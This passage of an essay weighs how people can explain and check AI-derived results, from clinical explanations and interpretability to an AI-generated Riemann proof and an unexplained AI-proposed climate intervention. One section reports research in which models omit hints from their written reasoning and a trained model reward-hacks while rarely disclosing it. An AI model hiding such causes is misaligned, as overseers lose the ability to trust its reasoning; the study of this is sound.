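The heat maps reduced the accuracy clinicians lost to biased predictions by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the loss remained, even though the evidence of bias was on the screen.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues found a worse effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), where explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Their participants were not doctors and the tasks were easier, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital. But both experiments count against requiring explanations as a safety measure without testing them on the people who will use them.

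Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the program's output changes. A doctor could lower an imaginary patient's age from 85 to 60 and find that the program no longer diagnoses pneumonia. This would test whether age caused the diagnosis, which a heat map cannot do.

### Asking the machine

Language models can describe their reasons in ordinary sentences, and reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often that reasoning is faithful. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether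 the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Some hints presented the answer as information the model had obtained without permission, which people would particularly want to know about. Claude mentioned those hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't a way to save space.

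The researchers also trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer suggested by a hint. The model learned to do so more than 99% of the time. In five of the six environments, however, it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases, so someone reading its reasoning there for signs of reward hacking would have found almost none.

These models are from early 2025, and later ones may disclose more or less. The questions were also easy enough that a model could use a hint without writing anything about it. On a long task, a model may need to write down its intermediate steps to get the answer, so what it writes is more likely to be part of how it got there. Even so, written reasoning that leaves out a cause is no evidence that the cause was absent.

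Readers are unlikely to notice this from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

A machine's explanation is more useful when the reader can check it. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, the mathematician Bryce Kerr starts on an AI-written proof by asking a machine for the proof's new ideas and overall plan, rather than by reading it. He then tries to fill in the details himself. If the machine has described the plan wrongly, he should get stuck.

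### Looking inside

Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59. Part of the network estimated the size of the sum, while another part worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The model had probably learned that description from people's explanations of addition.

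To find such steps, the researchers first made a more readable approximation of the network. Because it might not work the same way as the original, they tested their conclusions on the original too. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and they found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state first, because we would not expect the new answer if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

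The method is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of what the model was doing. It could take hours to understand how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words.

Intervening on a network can also give misleading results. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, later layers often took over part of its work, so the output changed less than the layer's normal importance would suggest. If changing a stated cause has no effect, the explanation may still be correct, and researchers should check whether another part of the network has compensated before they reject it.

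### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Looking inside a machine may explain how it found an answer, but people often want to know why the answer is good. They can sometimes learn this by studying the answers themselves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and humans did not.

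They collected positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one plan to another, and searched its internal activity for patterns that were stronger for the preferred plan. Each pattern was a candidate concept. They discarded those they could easily reconstruct from human games. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then played better in new positions where the concept applied. This is the prediction test from the start of the section, with a machine as the student.

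Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of chess puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and solved a fresh set. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the second set. Because there were only four players and no comparison group, practice or luck may explain some of the improvement. The players saw only positions and moves, with no explanation in words, so if they did learn the concepts, they learned them by studying examples until they could predict AlphaZero's moves more often.

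### Testing an explanation of a detector

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari had no expert to watch when they tried to understand the machine-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors that they published in a physics journal in 2025. They worked from the designs and their own knowledge of optics. One early design included an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before leaving the instrument. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he would have called it ridiculous if a student had proposed it. After months of work, the team realised that the ring probably used an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tested experimentally.

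Their explanation of the new layouts with two lasers is easy to test in a simulator. They say the mirror cancels the plain laser light and keeps the signal because the lasers run exactly out of step. If one laser is shifted by half a wavelength, the two run in step. By the same reasoning, the signs at the two outputs should then swap, so the mirror should cancel the signal instead and the detector should lose almost all its sensitivity. If the detector stayed just as sensitive, the explanation would be wrong, even if it fit the original design.

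### Shortening the Riemann proof

Mathematicians who wanted to understand the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis started with 17.4 million lines of code and no written argument. According to Techno-Science (2026), Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he wrote on X that this was a joke, and apologised. He also acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary.

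On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two shorter versions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, a reduction of 99.6%. The other, which they wrote to be more readable, has about 300,000. Both prove the same theorems as the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six different kernels accepted it.

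Sernau's team could cut so much so quickly because they could test each cut with a proof checker. If the checker still accepts a proof without a step, the step was not needed. The detector team's program similarly removed mirrors that made no difference to its designs. But a short proof can be harder to follow than a long one, which is presumably why the readable version is four times as long as the compact one.

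Several groups have also turned the code into ordinary mathematical prose. Root.cz reports versions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written largely with AI and neither fully reviewed by people. Srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to translate the proof within a few days, and that the team says it was the first. Every line of these texts may be correct, and a reader may still not know which lines matter. Terence Tao wrote that a machine's proof can lack the "penumbra" of insight that people acquire while looking for a proof, such as knowing which approaches fail and why.

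Someone who has that insight can often explain the argument briefly. In October OpenAI released a 49-page paper on a weaker version of the hypothesis. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised its argument in half a page. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines OpenAI's October proofs for methods that mathematicians could reuse. For each proof, it lists what is new, what comes from earlier work and which step most needs checking.

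### What Holtz's six pages prove

The Riemann proof has two main parts, which Bartosz Naskręcki sets out in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One part shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below √x, up to a small correction in the exponent, throughout long ranges of x. The other shows that they could not do so if the zeta function had a zero that contradicted the hypothesis.

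A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would make the sums swing by roughly x^0.6. If x is 10^20, the swings would reach about 10^12, a hundred times the limit of about 10^10. So no zero can have a real part above 1/2. The zeros the hypothesis concerns come in pairs symmetric about 1/2, so none can have a smaller real part either.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page version of the second part. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) shows that it is enough to look at the sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz weights the value at j⁴ by 4j³ (MeteoWeb, 2026), which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the weights make up for the growing gaps. If the resulting average grows no faster than T^(2+ε) for every positive ε, the Riemann Hypothesis follows. This is the old limit in another form, because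 the samples run up to about T⁴, whose square root is T². Holtz shows that the fourth powers, though far apart, are close enough together for a misplaced zero to affect the average noticeably. An upper limit on the average is enough, because a misplaced zero would push it too high as well as too low.

The note doesn't prove that the average stays below the limit. Holtz says in her abstract that this arithmetic bound is "not derived here", so a reader still has to rely on the Lean proof for it. The note explains why the bound implies the hypothesis, but not why the bound is true, which Naskręcki considers the difficult part. Holtz's title implies that the note explains more than it does. According to MeteoWeb, ChatGPT helped her write the note.

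Rubinstein's exposition, written with the help of three AI systems, goes further into the hard part but doesn't finish it. He posted 164 pages the day after the announcement and 265 the day after that. He reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in the language of classical number theory. He works through the simplest case in full but proves none of the hypotheses outright.

Root.cz describes one of the proof's central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, the only whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,000 is 0. The proof builds much more complicated objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large, and it gets its bound from the conflict between these requirements. It builds them with long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For sums up to x, a chain has about √x links.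 A reader can understand the divisibility idea in a minute, but nobody has yet shown in readable mathematics that the chains really produce such objects.

### Testing an explanation in mathematics

Mathematicians can change the assumptions of an argument and see whether the conclusion changes as it should, even though they cannot intervene on the primes. A useful test case is the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which has the same kind of symmetry as zeta but lacks zeta's connection with the primes and has zeros off the critical line. An explanation of the Riemann Hypothesis that relied on symmetry alone would also apply to this function, so it would be wrong. Holtz's argument passes this check because it starts from a sum over primes.

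An explanation should also help mathematicians predict where else the method works. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to a larger family of zeta functions. An independent check found that the new code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, which are supposed to match published theorems. According to Root.cz, somebody still has to confirm that they do. If the extension holds up, the method works beyond the original theorem, but this doesn't mean that anyone understands it, because a machine can extend a proof nobody understands by producing another one.

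### Explaining the simulated cooling

Scientists could use the same tests on the climate intervention. Suppose one of them suggests that it cools the simulated planet by making low clouds brighter. They can run the simulations again with the clouds' brightness held fixed. If the planet cools just as much, the explanation is wrong, or the simulation contains a second cause that takes over. If the cooling disappears, brighter clouds are part of the reason the *simulated* planet cools.

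The explanation would also imply something about real clouds that none of the simulations could confirm. Ship exhaust already brightens some low clouds, leaving tracks that satellites can see. If the intervention is supposed to work in a similar way, scientists could predict how much brighter those clouds should be and compare the prediction with satellite pictures before anyone tried the intervention.

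## Deciding whether to act: an unexplained climate intervention

The machine's proposal has cooled the planet in every simulation, but nobody can explain why, and warming does harm while people wait. A decision-maker could do nothing, act at once, run a small pilot first or wait for an explanation. A short calculation helps to compare these options. Its values are all invented, so it can show which facts matter most but not what anyone should do about the real climate.

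### Acting now

Suppose the intervention is worth 100 if it works cleanly. The unit could be lives or money, and the 100 stands for the harm from warming that the intervention would prevent. Doing nothing counts as zero. Suppose also that the intervention may have a hidden, irreversible harm, such as permanently weakening the rains that many farmers depend on, which would cost 2,000. If the chance of this harm is h, acting now is worth on average

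100 × (1 − h) − 2,000 × h = 100 − 2,100h.

Acting now has an expected value of zero when h, the chance of harm, is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. At a 10% chance of harm, acting now is worth 90 − 200 = −110, so people should do nothing even though the intervention would probably work.

Now suppose people would notice the harm early enough to stop before it became permanent, limiting the loss to 50. Acting then breaks even when the chance of harm is 100/150, or 67%. At a 10% chance of harm, it is worth 90 − 5 = 85. The intervention is as likely to go wrong as before, but the smaller loss makes it worth trying.

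### Paying for a pilot or an explanation

Suppose next that people can run a pilot, a small version of the intervention, and go ahead only if it reveals no harm. It catches nine harms in ten, never raises a false alarm and is itself harmless. With a 10% chance of harm, 900 of every 1,000 such interventions would be clean. The pilot would stop 90 of the harmful ones and miss 10. On average, then, piloting first is worth

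0.90 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 70,

before subtracting the cost of the pilot. An intervention that passes has a 10 in 910 chance of being harmful, or about 1.1%, which is well under 4.8%. People who would otherwise do nothing should pay up to 70 for this pilot.

A perfect explanation would reveal every harm in advance, so people would act only in the harmless cases, and the average would be 90. After a pilot this good, such an explanation adds only 20 to the average, so waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 20.

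The loss from waiting depends on how the benefit is spread over time. If the 100 comes evenly over fifty years, each year of delay loses 2 when the intervention is clean, or 1.8 on average, so the 20 offsets about eleven years of waiting. If all the benefit comes in the next ten years, each year of delay loses 9 on average, and the 20 offsets just over two years.

Research may also fail. If ten years of work has only an even chance of producing the explanation, then under the slower schedule, waiting loses 18 for an average gain of 10. But scientists can look for an explanation while the pilot runs, and the search causes no delay during that time.

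An explanation could be worth more than 20 if it showed how to remove the harm, as the discovery about vitamin C let parents keep heating milk and add potato. If the remedy made every harmful version safe, the average would rise to 100. A false explanation could have negative value, because people might trust it and skip the pilot.

### Where the answer changes

The table changes one assumption at a time. Where a figure is negative, people would do better not to act.

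| Assumption | Act now | Act after a clean pilot | Act after a perfect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values, 10% chance of harm | −110 | 70 | 90 |
| 2% chance of harm | 58 | 94 | 98 |
| 40% chance of harm | −740 | −20 | 60 |
| Harm costs 20,000 | −1,910 | −110 | 90 |
| Pilot catches only half of harms | −110 | −10 | 90 |
| Pilot wrongly stops a third of clean interventions | −110 | 40 | 90 |
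| Early stopping limits the loss to 50 | 85 | 89.5 | 90 |

If stopping works, the explanation is worth at most 5, so there is little reason to wait for it. If the pilot catches only half of harms, acting after a clean pilot is worth −10, so without an explanation it is better to do nothing. Waiting for an explanation is then worthwhile as long as the delay loses less than 90 in value. With the starting values, a clean pilot justifies acting only if the pilot catches more than 55% of harms.

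How much it is worth giving up for an explanation therefore depends mainly on how good a pilot can be. Drug trials can be very good, but a climate pilot has problems they don't, because there is only one planet to test on.

### How long a pilot takes

The average global summer temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 0.1 °C (Blackstock et al., 2009, *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*). If a pilot intervention also cooled the planet by 0.1 °C, natural variation could easily hide or imitate the effect in any one year.

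Averaging over n years reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/√n. By the usual 5% standard, researchers report an effect only if the average differs from the baseline by at least 1.96 of these reduced standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of passing that line, the true cooling must be another 0.84 larger, or 2.8 in all:

0.1 = 2.8 × 0.1/√n, so n = 2.8² ≈ 8 years.

Even then, researchers would miss a real effect of this size one time in five. The calculation also assumes that they know exactly what the temperature would have been without the pilot, and that each year's variation is independent of the last. But greenhouse gases keep warming the planet, and natural patterns such as El Niño can last from one year into the next. Blackstock and colleagues want the effect to be three times the uncertainty, which would take nine years under the same assumptions. When they used the measured pattern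 of natural variation and a pilot that grew stronger and weaker on a six-year cycle, they calculated that it would take 25 years.

Doubling the pilot's cooling would cut the time it takes to a quarter. By the simple calculation, a pilot with 0.2 °C of cooling would take about two years. But a stronger pilot also exposes people to more of whatever harm it is meant to reveal.

If the intervention were tried on one region first, its effect could take decades or longer to detect. Blackstock and colleagues put the standard deviation of summer temperatures at about 0.3 °C for the tropics and about 3 °C for a mid-latitude region. Detecting the same 0.1 °C would take about 70 years in the tropics and 7,000 in the mid-latitude region. Winds and ocean currents also carry heat in and out of a region, so the same effort would cool it less.

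A useful pilot has to be global, and it would not be small. If the method worked by putting sulphur in the stratosphere, cooling the planet by 0.1 °C would mean keeping roughly 200,000 tonnes of it there. *Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) says that a test on this scale could accurately be called deployment at reduced scale. It also says that tests would have to start decades before 2050 for such a method to be an option by then.

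### What a pilot can miss

These years are only enough to detect the benefit, which is cooling. The harm may be a change in rainfall, which is much harder to detect. MacMartin and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering*, simulated a full-scale intervention that holds warming at 1.5 °C. The change in global rainfall exceeded natural variation after 11 years. In many regions, though, local changes in temperature and rainfall still did not exceed natural variation by the end of the century.

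A change that stays hidden for decades is small compared with normal variation, which is partly reassuring. But a small fall in average rainfall could still ruin farmers who already get barely enough rain, and they might never be able to prove the cause.

MacMynowski and colleagues are more optimistic about testing than many critics. They used a climate model to simulate a slight dimming of the sun that repeatedly grows and fades, which makes its effect easier to separate from gradual warming. A ten-year test at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide could establish, with 90% confidence, that the temperature response to a full-strength intervention would be no more than 1.5 °C above the estimate. Measuring the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a stronger test. Slow effects, such as changes in ocean circulation, would not show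 up in a short test.

A short test can also make an intervention look worse than it is. Land responds to dimming faster than the ocean does, and monsoon rain depends on the temperature difference between them. In the simulations, the change in India's rainfall for each degree of global cooling could be about seven times larger with a two-year cycle than with sustained dimming. A decision-maker who saw this in a pilot might abandon an intervention that would have been fairly safe for India. Volcanic eruptions mislead in the same way, because their cooling is brief.

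Some harms may appear only at full strength. If half of the possible harms are like this and the pilot detects 90% of the others, it detects 45% overall, and acting after a clean pilot is worth −20. The model's results for dimming are somewhat reassuring. Over more than two thirds of the Earth's surface, the temperature response per unit of dimming was within 25% of its value when the dimming was four times as strong. Rainfall scaled less regularly. Scientists could run the same check on the unexplained intervention in their simulations, but they wouldn't know whether the mechanism that makes it work on the real planet scales up in the same way.

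Without a known mechanism, the people running the pilot would also have to guess which of thousands of measurements might reveal the harm. They couldn't justify the figure of nine harms in ten either, because that would require a reasonably complete list of possible harms. An explanation is therefore probably worth much more than 20 for this intervention.

### Aerosols have an explanation and still need testing

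Stratospheric aerosol injection, another method of cooling the planet, shows how far an explanation helps. It would put tiny particles, or a gas that forms them, into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did this naturally, and the planet cooled for a while afterwards.

O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, quote a review that calls it "virtually certain" that this kind of intervention would lower the average global temperature. But climate models differ on regional effects, including changes in rainfall, and on damage to the ozone layer. This is partly because the particles form and clump together on a scale too small for the models to simulate. A particle's size affects where it travels and how much sunlight it reflects, so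 small differences in how models represent the particles can lead to large differences in the predicted effects.

The effects also depend on where people release the particles. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) compares simulations of five release plans that all keep the world at the same average temperature. Releasing particles over the equator reduces tropical rainfall most for each degree of cooling, while releasing them at 60 degrees north and south cools the Arctic too much and the tropics too little. Someone who knows only that particles reflect sunlight can predict that the planet will cool, but not which regions will get less rain.

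Even models that reproduce the past climate can disagree about the future. From the late 1950s to the mid-1980s, the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, suffered a drought. Blackstock and colleagues report that climate models reproduce it far better when they include both greenhouse gases and pollution particles, which cooled some parts of the ocean more than others. Yet the same models disagreed about whether the Sahel would become wetter or drier this century as greenhouse gases rose and pollution fell.

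An explanation does not replace testing, but it helps people decide what to test. O'Loughlin and Visioni recommend a risk register, a list of what scientists may have wrong, with the chance of each error and how much it would matter. For aerosols, the list can include particle growth and reactions with ozone. Researchers can then design an experiment for an item that is both doubtful and important. O'Loughlin and Visioni discuss a hypothetical experiment that would release a tonne of sulphur dioxide near the pole to see how the plume spreads. They stress that small experiments cannot settle most questions about the global climate, but can improve the models used to study them.

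The most important entry in the register for the unexplained intervention would be "why it works", and nobody could break that question into smaller ones.

Experts disagree about aerosols even with all this knowledge. In September 2026 the physicist David Keith said that decades of research had found no "showstopper" risks and that the harms looked small compared with the benefits, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He meant fairly small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres. The same month, the UN Environment Programme concluded that the evidence does not support reflecting sunlight as a viable response to climate change, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*. The agency pointed to large gaps in knowledge and the lack of any global system for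 governing the practice.

Keith's confidence is based on a large body of research into a known mechanism, so even someone who fully agrees with him about aerosols has no reason to extend that confidence to the machine's proposal.

### Stopping gets harder with time

Being able to stop raised the acceptable chance of harm from 4.8% to 67%, so it matters whether people really could stop. The particles fall out of the stratosphere unless someone keeps replacing them, but stopping would still be difficult because carbon dioxide would have kept building up while the aerosols masked its warming.

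Suppose, again with invented numbers, that greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.25 °C every ten years, and an intervention cancels this for forty years, so that it is offsetting 1 °C of warming by the end. If it suddenly stops and nearly all of that warming returns within ten years, the planet warms by about 1.25 °C in that decade, five times the usual rate. This rapid warming is called termination shock. Farmers and forests that might have adapted over forty years would have only ten years to do so. War or an economic collapse could stop the intervention even if nobody decided to end it.

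The loss from stopping therefore grows with the amount of warming that the intervention hides. Acting breaks even when the chance of harm is

100 ÷ (100 + loss).

The result is 67% if stopping early costs 50, 17% if stopping after some decades costs 500, and back at 4.8% if stopping then costs 2,000. Unless emissions fall, the intervention becomes harder to stop every year, which weakens the case for approving it on the grounds that it can be stopped.

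People could avoid the shock by winding the intervention down slowly. But if they are stopping because it does harm, the harm continues in the meantime.

Blackstock and colleagues warn that some effects might take years or decades of full use to detect, and that the climate might by then be committed to a much larger change. Stopping as soon as the harm became visible would then be too late to avoid most of it.

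Nobody knows how quickly the effects of the unexplained intervention would fade. They might disappear within a month or last for centuries. A pilot could help if scientists switched it off and watched what happened, and they should do this before anyone relies on being able to stop the intervention.

### When nobody knows the probability

Defenders of precaution may object that the whole calculation depends on a made-up 10% chance of harm. That probability cannot come from counting cases. By the rule of three, we would need to see the intervention do no harm on about 63 planets to show that the chance is below 4.8%.

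Simulations can't supply it either. The machine searched for an intervention that does well in simulations, so a good result there is weak evidence. A formal proof about a model would have the same limitation. Michalak and Platt (2026), in *The Algorithmic Planet*, add that physics-based climate models contain hundreds of simplified formulas whose combined behaviour scientists don't always understand. They are especially doubtful about tipping points, thresholds at which a small push causes a large and perhaps irreversible change. A tipping point in a simulation is often very hard to distinguish from an error in the model or a simple programming bug. The harm that costs 2,000 may well involve a tipping point.

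If the probabilities are unknown, one precautionary rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −2,000 for acting and zero for doing nothing, so following the rule means doing nothing.

This rule ignores how likely the harm is. It would forbid the intervention even if the chance of harm were one in a million and acting were worth almost 100 on average. A more careful version applies only when people have a serious reason to fear a catastrophe, cannot estimate its probability and would give up comparatively little by avoiding it. The unexplained intervention may meet the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on how bad the warming is.

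Defenders of action reply that inaction harms people too. Its score of zero is only a baseline, and people would still be dying of heat. Suppose that without the intervention there is some chance of a further catastrophe, scored at −3,000, which the intervention would prevent. The worst outcome of doing nothing is then −3,000, and the rule that forbade the intervention now recommends it. The rule can't be applied until someone decides which catastrophes to take seriously, and that decision depends partly on how probable they are.

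Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, object to such comparisons because they tend to present technology as the only possible response to climate change. People can also cut emissions faster, and they may try less hard to do so if they expect an intervention to rescue them. This is a fair criticism of a calculation with only two options. We can account for it by subtracting the value of the lost emission cuts from the value of a clean intervention. If the lost cuts are worth 30, a clean intervention is worth 70, acting now breaks even at 3.4% instead of 4.8%, and acting after the clean pilot is worth 43 instead of 70.

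Expected value is still somewhat useful without an exact probability. To reject acting now, a decision-maker only has to judge that the chance of harm is above 4.8%. That seems reasonable for an intervention that nobody has tried or can explain. To approve acting after the clean pilot, she only has to judge that the chance of harm was below one in three before the pilot. But these thresholds depend on the size of the harm, set here at 2,000, which is as uncertain as its probability. If the harm were 20,000, the first threshold would be 0.5% and the second less than 5%.

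Precaution and expected value therefore lead to the same decision about acting now but to different ones after a pilot with no observed problems, when the expected value may be positive and a catastrophe is still possible.

### Who may consent

Suppose the benefit of 100 combines a gain of 150 for most of the world with a loss of 50 for one region that gets less rain. The total is still positive, but people in that region have no reason to agree to the intervention. The philosopher Martin Bunzl contrasts climate intervention with medicine, where researchers can test a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk (*Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, The Nation). Since a useful climate pilot is global, the question of consent comes up before the pilot, not just before full use.

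People have already refused much smaller experiments. Keith worked on a project that planned to release mineral dust from a balloon in Sweden. Its opponents included the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people. The council's vice-president, Åsa Larsson Blind, said the experiment was part of developing a technology that went against what they believed people should do about climate change. Prospect's *Scientists want to block out the sun. How worried should we be?* (2025) reports that the project ended in 2024. The same year, the city council of Alameda in California cancelled an experiment with sea-salt spray. O’Loughlin and Visioni note that critics and reporters blamed the researchers' lack of openness with local people.

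The Saami objection was mainly to the experiment's purpose, not its physical danger, so showing that a release is harmless does not answer Larsson Blind. O'Loughlin and Visioni think stating the purpose openly can ease such worries, since the experiments are meant to improve models and not to prepare for use. This may reassure some people, but others oppose research because it makes later use easier, whatever the researchers intend.

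Chukwumerije Okereke, a Nigerian climate scholar, has argued that research into reflecting sunlight would risk millions of African lives in the interests of richer countries. He is one of hundreds of academics who have asked governments to agree not to use the technique. Supporters of the research reply that warming also endangers people who never agreed to it. That is a good reason to consider the intervention, but it does not entitle anyone to decide for the people who would bear its risks.

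Unanimous consent is impossible, because eight billion people will not agree and those not yet born can't be asked. Requiring it would also prevent anyone from building a power station. Governments usually consent on behalf of their citizens instead. That consent is weaker where a government does not represent the people most at risk, and it is unclear how many governments must agree. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), from a British agency that funds research on climate cooling, says there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology, who would control it or on what terms. In two studies that ARIA funded, politics, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than the climate did, and scientific experts were often overlooked. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, likewise sees states and companies pursuing these technologies to gain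 a strategic edge.

The winners could offer to compensate the losers. In the example, a payment of 60 to the dry region would leave everyone better off. But if a region has to prove that the intervention caused its drought, it may have to wait until the end of the century, because natural variation can hide local changes for that long. A fairer fund would pay for any severe drought that occurred while the intervention was running, whatever the cause. It would sometimes pay for natural droughts, and that cost should count against the intervention.

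The missing explanation also weakens any consent a government gives, because nobody can tell it what would make its monsoon respond differently from the simulated one. The government might still reasonably agree to a small, temporary pilot under controls it trusts, but it would have much less reason to agree to an intervention it could neither understand nor stop.

### Using it in stages

Staged use begins small and grows only while predetermined conditions hold. The early stages are easy to abandon, and people who doubt the intervention have a say at each step. The procedure below would suit the unexplained intervention, though its limits are illustrative.

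1. **Name the decision-maker.** Before anything is released, the participating governments should agree on a body that can start, limit and stop the intervention, and on who can overrule it. The developers of the machine, and anyone who profits from the intervention, should have no vote. Regions at particular risk should have one, and perhaps the power to stop a stage from starting.

2. **Do the work that risks nothing.** Scientists should test the proposal in models that the machine never used, look for an explanation and check it against real clouds. At the same time they should record rainfall, ozone and ocean conditions, because they will need a baseline. For some ecological measurements, Blackstock and colleagues think this could take decades.

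3. **Run a limited pilot.** If the proposal survives, the body could approve a pilot that cools the planet by no more than 0.1 °C. If it stopped, only that much warming would return. The plan should say in advance how long the pilot will last, and the operators should switch it off at least once to see how quickly its effects fade.

4. **Monitor more than the average temperature.** In the simulations that Petchetti and Visioni studied, the global temperature could not reliably show which of the five release plans was in use. A combination of regional and global measurements could, but only about 8 to 14 years after the start. Monitors should therefore follow each vulnerable region separately. They should work for someone other than the operators and publish their data.

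5. **Write the stopping rule first.** Suppose monitors watch 100 independent measurements, and each has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. If the rule is too sensitive, the pilot will stop for no reason, and if officials adjust it after seeing the results, they can explain away a real harm. One answer is to use a stricter limit and require two bad years in a row, much as Petchetti and Visioni do in their statistics. For a harm that could become irreversible within two years, it would be better to stop at the first sign and accept more false alarms.

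6. **Make each increase a new decision.** The pilot should end on a fixed date unless the body votes to continue. Before any increase, it should estimate again how likely a hidden harm is and what stopping would cost at the new level. If emissions are not falling, the second figure will keep rising, and the body should set a ceiling on how much warming the intervention may hide. It should also keep spare equipment and money for a slow shutdown.

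The proposal would now be at the second step. It has no explanation and has not been tested on the real planet, and no existing body could carry out the first step. Scientists can begin the second step anyway, since looking for a mechanism and measuring clouds puts nobody at risk. A pilot should wait until somebody has the authority to stop it. Until then, nobody can count on limiting the loss to 50, so the intervention has to be judged as if the loss would be 2,000.
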